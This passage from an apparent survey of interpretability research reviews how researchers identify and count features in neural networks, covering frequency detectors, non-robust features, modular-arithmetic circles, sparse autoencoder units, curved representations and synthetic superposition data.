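The weights show that these neurons get their strongest inputs from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one that responds to high-frequency textures and one that responds to low-frequency textures. Every detector uses the same two groups but arranges them differently in space. In a simplified version, a detector for detail on the left adds the high-frequency activation on the left to the low-frequency activation on the right, then subtracts the other two. If the left side is detailed and the right side is smooth, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. For the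 mirror image it is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A picture that is detailed on both sides gives 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, so detail alone does not activate the neuron.

Neurons in the next layer use the detectors' output mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons there most strongly connected to the detectors, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. Many of them respond the same way whichever side is detailed. The team did not remove the detectors to see which of the network's answers changed, so the evidence for how the network uses them comes from reading the weights.

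Similar neurons exist in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already described what appears to be the same kind of neuron under another name. They showed blurred shapes to a vision network and found "blur-contrast boundary units", which respond best to boundaries between regions of high and low blur.

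Something comparable may exist in animals. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed 5,100 photographs to mice while recording neurons in the part of the brain that first processes vision. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, used it to generate images that should excite the neuron but differ from one another as much as possible, and showed these to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the generated images produced an average of 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image.

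Many of these mouse neurons responded to any section of a fine texture on one side of their part of the visual field, and to a fixed, coarser pattern on the other. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to detect the boundaries of objects, which is also the main use of the detectors in InceptionV1. The match is only partial, because InceptionV1's detectors respond to low frequencies in general rather than to one fixed pattern.

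### A property that people cannot see

High-low frequency detectors were unexpected, but anyone can see what they detect. A person would not notice, however, if the faint pattern in the cat and dog example were reversed. When a picture of a cat has both pointed ears and the pattern, the classifier's sum is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, and it answers "cat". If someone alters the pixels just enough to reverse the pattern, the sum becomes 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, and the answer changes to "dog". Ilyas and colleagues call a feature *non-robust* if it is useful on ordinary data but stops being useful when someone can make small changes like this to the input.

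"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment meant to show that ordinary photographs contain features that classifiers can use but people do not recognise. The researchers first trained a classifier in the usual way. For each training picture, they then chose a new class at random, altered the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the picture to that class, and replaced the picture's label with the new class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person.

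They trained new networks on this set and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned something from the alterations that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs. If the alterations were only noise that happened to fool the first classifier, the new network should have done little better than guessing.

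The alterations might have made the images look slightly like cats, and the networks might have learned from that. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made a second version in which the old class determined the new label, so that every dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A network that relied on what dogs look like would then label every real dog a cat and score worse on the test. The new networks still did far better than guessing.

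| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels determined by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took a network trained to resist small alterations and built a training set that kept mostly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on that set produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly resistant to such alterations. This suggests that vulnerability to these alterations comes partly from the data, not only from how networks learn.

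Non-robust features would also explain why an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the set in which the old class determined the new label. The types that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original classifier, as one would expect if the networks pick up similar features.

Some alterations fool a network without involving a feature, however. Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues' evidence for non-robust features is stronger than the fact that a network was fooled, because networks trained on their alterations could classify new, unaltered pictures.

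The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that features of this kind exist, but it doesn't identify any of them or the neurons or directions that carry them. They conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation of the networks can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the networks compute. That conclusion seems too strong for properties that are merely unfamiliar, because people can learn to understand some of those.

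### An unfamiliar method for a familiar task

Researchers did learn to understand an unfamiliar property of the modular-addition network. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

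The network soon gave the right answer for all the training pairs but not for others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place the numbers on circles and add angles.

The method works the same way on an ordinary clock face. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. A network can do this with the sines and cosines of the two angles, using the identities

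cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 270 and 150 degrees, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score nearly as high, at 0.87. A second circle, with steps of 150 degrees instead of 30, widens the gap. On this circle the correct answer again scores 1, while its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer and 0 for its neighbours.

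With 113 numbers, there are 56 possible circles of this kind, each with its own step size, or frequency. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It was still unclear how a layer that only adds and applies ReLU can multiply sines by cosines. Researchers gave the three successive answers mentioned earlier, the latest being that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral.

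Later work has found the circles in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in a diffusion model, a network that generates images, after it learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But when researchers first looked for circles in networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number, they found a mixture of all frequencies with no obvious pattern.

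*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had placed the numbers on the circle. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which the sequence repeats. When the numbers are placed on a circle in this order, multiplying them becomes adding their positions. For instance, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁸. Because the sequence repeats every six steps, 3⁸ equals 3², which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remained, and the network used much the same method as for addition.

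### Testing a property that has no name

A property without a name can still meet the two requirements in Barez and colleagues' definition, *prediction* and *intervention*. Researchers can also check for *recurrence*, meaning that the property appears in other networks that learned the same task. The addition network is a good test case, and the proposed property is the angle of the sum a + b on each circle.

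The evidence from prediction is strong. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the middle layer that they predicted would carry the sine and cosine of this angle on each of the five circles. The predicted sine or cosine accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation along each direction. A formula that adds up the five scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When they replaced the outputs with that formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula leaves out was apparently making the network slightly less accurate.

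Researchers can read properties even from random networks, so prediction would not be enough without intervention. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than guessing when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. The comparison matters because almost any network fails if it is damaged enough, but the explanation also correctly predicted which parts this network could do without.

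Circles recur across networks, but how many a network uses and how it combines them depend on its design and training. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same behaviour in networks with different numbers of layers, amounts of training data and primes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, describes later research in which changes to the training settings produced different mechanisms. Transformers used only a few frequencies, while simpler networks with one middle layer used all the available ones.

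The angle of the sum can therefore reasonably be called a feature of this network, though not of every network that adds. The tests were unusually easy to apply, because researchers could check all 12,769 inputs and already knew the mathematics of circles. The structure in the multiplication networks looked like a mess until someone put the numbers in the right order, so failing to find a simple property is weak evidence that there is none.

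### When prediction and intervention disagree

Biological models are a natural place to look for unfamiliar properties because they learn from sequences that people cannot read like text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied p-IgGen, a model that generates antibodies, which are immune system proteins, one amino acid at a time. The body assembles the gene for part of each antibody from several segments, including one of six called IGHJ1 to IGHJ6. Haque and colleagues asked whether the model represents which of these six an antibody comes from.

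Using a sparse autoencoder trained on 1.8 million antibody sequences, Haque and colleagues found evidence that a model that generates antibodies represents IGHJ4, a gene segment that encodes part of the antibody. A simple classifier identified the segment from the autoencoder's units with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no errors. The best individual units were also easy to interpret, since they fired on the part of the antibody that the segment encodes. But when the researchers amplified such units, the model did not reliably generate more antibodies with IGHJ4. They suggest that some of the units merely mark positions that vary little between antibodies.

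They then tried an *ordered* sparse autoencoder. It is trained so that the first few units reproduce the activations as well as they can alone, then the first few plus one more, and so on. This encourages the early units to capture broad properties and leaves the details to later ones. Amplifying unit 12 increased the share of generated antibodies with IGHJ4 (the correlation between amplification and share was 0.94), while amplifying unit 49 reduced it (−0.98). A standard program still recognised all 1,000 antibodies in a library generated with unit 12 amplified.

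The units that worked were harder to interpret because they fired across much of the sequence rather than at one recognisable place. Haque and colleagues propose that the model has to indicate early on which segment it will produce, so the relevant activity need not occur where the segment appears. Using ordered autoencoders, they also found units that could steer two other antibody models, with 13 million and 764 million weights. The correlations in those models, this time for IGHJ6, were 0.87 and 0.99.

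The p-IgGen experiment shows that a unit can predict a property very well without controlling it. It is too early to conclude that ordered autoencoders are generally better for steering, because the two types differed in more than the ordering. The ordered one had fewer units and trained on only 100,000 sequences. Haque and colleagues also steered with only a few units, and they call for more exhaustive tests.

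Immunologists had named the six segments long before the study, so it did not discover a new biological concept. Haque and colleagues needed those names to select the units. For general protein models, researchers can use large databases of labelled proteins to describe units automatically. Antibodies have no comparable database, so finding a property that biologists have not named would be even harder.

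### A familiar label that does not fit

A property's name can also mislead. The automatic procedure labelled another unit in Llama 3.1, unit 30028 in layer 29, "references to coffee". Ronge and his coauthors found that it fires on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and the unit responds to the token "coff", whatever the word means.

Suppressing the unit confirmed this. The model normally completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral with "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the unit, the model wrote "casket" instead, so it had lost the word but kept the meaning. If they had used only prompts about drinks, the same intervention might have looked like good evidence for a coffee feature.

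The mistake is easy to make because most text containing "coff" is about coffee, so a language model given examples of such text will reasonably propose "coffee" as the description. Telling the two explanations apart requires inputs that fit only one of them, such as "espresso", which refers to coffee without containing "coff", or "coffin", which contains "coff" but doesn't refer to coffee. The unit in layer 18 fires on "espresso", which is one reason to trust its label.

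Other units in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* had similar problems. One labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences but responded equally to exposure in photography. A unit for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. One labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

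Even roughly correct descriptions can suggest differences between units that do not show up in their responses. Layer 18 has five units with descriptions related to coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and his coauthors listed ten words or phrases to suit each description and measured how strongly all five units responded to each list. The intended unit was the most active on only two of the five lists. Someone who wanted to change how the model writes about cafés could not reliably choose the right unit from the descriptions.

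These examples do not show how often labels are wrong, because Ronge and his coauthors chose them to illustrate problems and used one model and one family of autoencoders. They also found units with abstract labels that fitted well, such as one for regret and sadness. A label may fail because the description is wrong or because the unit itself combines several concepts. The "coff" unit seems consistent, since it fires on those letters and suppressing it removes a word that contains them. It is therefore a reasonable candidate for a feature once somebody corrects the label.

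## One feature or several: dimension, grain and uniqueness

Five sparse autoencoder units at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 have descriptions related to coffee. The model may have five coffee features, or it may have one that the autoencoder divided into five. To decide, a researcher needs a rule for counting features as well as a rule for recognising them. Counting is difficult because a single feature may take up several dimensions, an autoencoder with more units may divide the same feature more finely, and two training runs on the same activations may produce different sets of units.

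### Features with more than one dimension

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) question this and define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature can therefore occupy a line, a plane or a space with more dimensions.

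Listing the strengths of any two ordinary features side by side would also give two numbers per input, so the definition needs a way to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its axes so that its numbers fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- **Independent parts.** p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b. An example is the latitude and longitude of places mentioned in a text.
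- **Parts that never co-occur.** The data divides into separate portions, and in one of them b is always zero. An example is a dog's breed, stored as a list with one number per breed, of which only one is ever nonzero.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift meets either condition. It then counts as one feature, however many numbers it needs.

Under this rule, the pair (c, r) for cat+car reduces to "cat" and "car" if the strengths c and r vary independently. It does not reduce to the sum and the difference, because c − r can never be larger than c + r, so knowing one limits the other. By the same reasoning, the eggs and cubes have two features if colour and shape are independent in the pictures. But the answer depends on the data. If most cubes were red, colour and shape would no longer be independent, even if the network treated them exactly as before.

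The days of the week are the best-known candidate for an irreducible feature. In layer 7 of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they lie in order around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The two coordinates are not independent. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. Rotating the axes does not make them independent, because the squares of the two coordinates still add up to 1.

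The second condition is harder to apply to seven separate points. A straight line can pass through two of them, so two sevenths of the data could count as a portion in which one coordinate is always zero. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the strict conditions with two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations of the axes. The *mixture index* is the largest share of the data within a narrow band around a line. An ideal heptagon with equally common days would have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29. GPT-2's weekdays have a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits, so they are less tidy than the ideal heptagon but still more circle-like than most groups Engels and colleagues examined.

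To find such groups, they looked for sets of similar directions in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two directions, but most points would then need both. Because the loss penalises active units, training tends to produce many directions spread around the circle, each covering a small arc. Neighbouring directions are similar, so grouping similar directions recovers the circle. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th for irreducibility, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

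### Testing the weekday circle

A circle in the activations could be a by-product of how words occur together in text, so Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use it. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 answered 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, although its activations also contain the circle.

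For the intervention, the researchers trained a probe to read a day's position on the circle from the activations of Mistral and Llama. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's position with Thursday's and set everything else in the activations to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from the rest of the activations. If the model uses the circle to represent the day, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about Thursday.

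They also moved the activations to points inside and outside the circle and recorded which day Mistral gave as its answer. They conclude that the model reads the day from the angle. Neither coordinate alone gives the angle (Tuesday and Sunday, for example, share their first coordinate), so this is good evidence that the model uses the plane as one feature. The representation also seems to be continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday.

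The plane that the sparse autoencoder found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as the probe. Engels and colleagues measured how far an intervention moved the model's scores from the old answer to the new one, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. The autoencoder's plane gave −2.01 and the probe gave −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, but the probe's effect vanished.

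Most of the other high-scoring groups had no meaning that Engels and colleagues could recognise, and they do not know whether irreducible features are rare or whether their method misses them. The definition is also purely statistical, so researchers still need interventions to show that a model uses a feature. GPT-2's weekday feature, for example, scores well even though GPT-2 cannot do the task.

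### Curved representations

A circle is a simple curved representation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has a more complicated one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict whether the next word fits, the model has to compute how many characters the current line already contains, because its input has no character counts.

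When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The count alone is enough to locate a point on the curve, but the curve does not fit on a line or in a plane. A probe that reads a single direction could still account for 98.5% of the variation in the count, so its accuracy does not show that the count is a one-dimensional feature.

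Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the limit of about 50. When they replaced the position on the curve for 42 with the positions for other counts, it changed whether the model broke the line.

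The curve has two advantages over a straight line. With 150 positions along a straight line, either the highest counts need very large activations or neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Transformers compare two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the result would be proportional to the count times the width. For a width of 50, a count of 40 would give 2,000 and a count of 60 would give 3,000, with no peak near 50. On curves, the result is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found a component that rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which produces a peak just before the line of text is full.

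Their sparse autoencoder, a variant with 10 million units, represented the count with ten units. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two were active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues could closely reconstruct the curve from those ten units. They regard the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but say that using the ten features imposes a "complexity tax", because a researcher has to follow many interactions between units instead of a single rotation.

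Similar structure exists in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports units in openly available models that are also active over limited ranges of positions, and notes that automatic labels often fail to describe their role in counting. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model's activations with an idealised helix, which accounts for 69% of their variation for counts from 20 to 150 but 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Training the model to match the helix raised the first figure to 93%. Yet that model's line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for a version trained directly on the task, so a closer match to the helix is not necessarily a closer match to what the task requires.

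Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways an autoencoder can capture a curve. It can learn a small group of directions whose combinations contain the whole curve, or it can cover the curve with many units that each respond to a short stretch. In the second case, the number of units depends on how finely the autoencoder divides the curve, so counting them does not give the number of features.

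### Feature splitting

Something similar happens with features that are not obviously curved. In *feature splitting*, a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named it in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training autoencoders of different sizes on the same small language model. In the autoencoder with 512 units, one unit responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Three units did so in the autoencoder with 4,096 units, and many more did in the one with 16,384.

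Of the three units that responded to base64, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The difference between letters and digits matters for the model's predictions because two digits in a row usually form a single token, so the token after a single-digit token is unlikely to be another digit. The digit unit therefore raised the probability of digits much less than the letter unit did.

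Longer lists lead to splitting because extra units can reduce the error without raising the penalty for active units. Suppose that a layer's activations are (1, 0.2) for letters in base64 and (1, −0.2) for digits. An autoencoder with one unit for both can use the direction (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 each time. With two units, it can reproduce both points exactly, and still only one unit is active at a time. If the letters also differ slightly among themselves, an even longer list can reduce the error further.

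Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an autoencoder would find if its list of units were long enough. A shorter list would summarize them, with one unit standing for a cluster of similar features. The list's length would then matter less, because a researcher could start with a coarse list and look at a finer one where the details matter. But they also found that units in one list can both split and merge to form the units in the next, so the lists do not form a neat tree.

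### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether longer lists approach such an ideal set. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units do not break down into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they took units from a larger autoencoder and added them one at a time to a smaller one. If a new unit reduces the error, it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already had that information, and adding the unit duplicates it. They could usually predict the result from *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Units whose similarity to every unit in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 tended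 to reduce the error.

In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 units, 657 units fell below this threshold when compared with the units of a 768-unit autoencoder. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder had no similar unit, and its error was 22% higher where the "make sure" unit was active than elsewhere, compared with 13% higher for the larger autoencoder. The smaller autoencoder's list of features was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

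However, a longer list of units is not necessarily more atomic. Leask and colleagues point out that it may have a single unit for "blue square" instead of separate units for "blue" and "square", because the penalty for active units favours combinations.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a first one had learned. It rewrote each as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a multiple-choice test, a language model received descriptions of the parts and picked the original direction from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

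Einstein's direction therefore does not seem to be atomic, but the parts do not fully replace it. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest could be error, or could include something specific to Einstein that the general parts leave out, such as memorised facts about him. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the length of the list to suit the task, and do not claim to know whether canonical units exist. They studied two fairly small models and did not test the largest autoencoders.

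### Agreement between random seeds

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different lists of features. An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 units, on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the units across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a unit as shared only if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart, both in the weights that read the activations and in the weights that write them.

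Only 42% of the units were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched units were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, yet its nearest available counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, descriptions predicted activity better for units that appeared in more autoencoders.

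Agreement depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that more than 90% of units were shared in GPT-2, but they used shorter lists and ReLU autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose mostly used the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active units and sets the others to zero. They confirmed that ReLU autoencoders agree more across seeds, and found that longer training increased agreement while longer lists reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of units is a useful way to divide up activation space but not the list of features that the model uses.

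### Real features and unstable methods

Low agreement between autoencoders does not prove that there are no real features, because they can find the same plane and divide it differently. For example, suppose a feature occupies a plane, as the weekdays do. One autoencoder learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reproduce every point in the plane with at most two active units. But each direction is 60 degrees from its closest match, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two autoencoders share no units by the 0.7 criterion.

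*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and checked how often each unit had a close match in the others. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, layers and criteria differ.

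The unstable units mattered less to the reconstruction of the activations and to the model's predictions. Removing them did little harm to either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones to allow for the unstable units' lower activity. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments more often for unstable units and phrases more often for stable ones.

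The individual directions changed from seed to seed, but together the unstable units occupied much the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues also produced this pattern with artificial data in which several known features shared a plane. The space in GPT-2 has many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable units, so it may contain many separate features or small groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable unit comes from a shared space that each run divides differently.

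They repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable units disappeared. Automatic descriptions could still score well on the random model, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia. Agreement across seeds therefore reflects something about trained models that those scores do not measure.

If real features exist and the runs disagree because of the method, a better method should make them agree without describing the activations less accurately. The evidence is mixed. At a similar number of active units, 81% of the ReLU autoencoder's units were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the ReLU autoencoder accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss of accuracy by collecting the directions that recurred most often across several runs and training a new autoencoder from them,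 but no single training run has yet achieved this.

If there is a fixed list of features, more data and more runs should also help researchers find it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable units fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the share of units unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, apparently towards a level above zero. Both results count against the idea that every unit belongs to one fixed list, but they are compatible with shared planes, because each new run can divide a plane in a new way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to match whole groups of units across runs and check whether intervening on matched groups changes the model's output in the same way. If the groups fail to match, or if equally accurate lists lead to different predictions about interventions, there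 is probably no unique set of features to find. Good performance alone cannot settle this, because, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible.

Bricken and colleagues trained two small language models from different random seeds, then trained an autoencoder on each. The activity of a typical unit in one autoencoder had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. This suggests that the units reflect something both models learned, though the two autoencoders could also share a bias.

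Such a bias would make runs agree on the wrong units. A bias towards combinations, for example, could lead every run to learn "blue square" even if the network computes with "blue" and "square". Intervening on the network can help identify the right units. If changing one colour direction turns blue squares into red squares and blue circles into red circles, the network handles colour separately from shape. If it also responds to blue squares in a way that its responses to "blue" and "square" do not predict, there is a case for counting "blue square" as a separate feature.

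## Synthetic features and the case for making them independent

It is hard to tell whether a network computes with "blue square" or with "blue" and "square" when nobody knows which features its data contain. Experimenters can remove much of this uncertainty by generating the data themselves. They choose a list of features, draw a random value for each, and train a small network on the resulting data. They usually make the features independent of one another.

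### The recipe

Much later work generates synthetic features the way Elhage and colleagues did. Each sample is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The numbers are independent of one another. With five features and S = 0.8, three samples could be (0, 0.71, 0, 0, 0), (0.24, 0, 0, 0.93, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). About a third of the samples would contain only zeros, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. The network has to compress each list into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reproduce it.

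Elhage and colleagues wanted the data to share three properties they believe natural features have. One is sparsity. Most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Sparsity also controls how often features interfere with each other. With S = 0.8, a given pair of features is active together in 4% of samples, but with S = 0.99 this falls to 0.01%.

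The second property is that there are more features than neurons. A language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and there are probably more such people than the model has neurons. If the small network had as many dimensions as features, it could give each feature its own dimension, and superposition would be unnecessary.

Features also differ in importance. For a network that has to tell breeds of dog apart, detecting floppy ears reduces the loss more than detecting most other things. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature is 30% less important than the one before it, so an error on the first feature adds nearly 900 times as much to the loss as the same error on the last. These differences lead training to favor some features over others when the network doesn't have room for all of them.

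The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has no such justification. Elhage and colleagues call it "arbitrary" and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural. The uniform distribution does make a feature's strength vary, so the network has to reproduce that strength as well as whether the feature is present.

### Two meanings of "uniform"

"Uniform" has two meanings in this research. It can describe a single feature's values, as when an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It can also mean that all features are alike, as in what Elhage and colleagues call "uniform superposition", where the features are independent and have the same sparsity and importance.

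Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use notation that separates the two meanings of "uniform". They write each feature as xᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and vᵢ is its strength. The first meaning concerns the distribution of vᵢ. The second is that uᵢ has the same probability of being 1 for every feature, and that the loss treats all features equally. An experimenter can change either without changing the other. For example, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, always draw strengths uniformly, but they compare equally common features with features whose frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do.

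| | Strength of an active feature | Chance of being active | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Usually the same for all | Decreasing in some experiments, equal in others |
| Jermyn and colleagues | Uniform from 0 to 1 | The same for all, or a power law | Equal |
| Guo and colleagues | Uniform from 0 to 2 | The same for all, or a power law | Equal |

Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. The narrower networks represented some features well and barely represented the rest. Because the features were all alike, this split must have come from the limited space in the networks and from chance events in training. When the features had different frequencies, the more common ones were more likely to be represented. Researchers who started with unequal features could easily have missed that the split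 doesn't depend on the inequality.

The shape of the strength distribution seems to matter less. Guo and colleagues derived approximate formulas for the loss when there are very many features and only a small share of them are active. These formulas depend on the strengths only through their mean and variance. This suggests that an exponential distribution with the same mean and variance would produce a similar loss, although the networks they trained had uniform strengths.

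### The argument for known, independent features

The case for this kind of data has five steps:

1. To trace a feature to the weights, a researcher has to know what the feature is and which samples contain it.
2. Natural data come without a list of their features.
3. Generated data come with one, because the experimenter wrote it.
4. If the features are independent, a neuron's response to one of them is not a by-product of its response to another.
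5. A neuron that responds to several of them is therefore mixing features that are separate in the data, so it is polysemantic.

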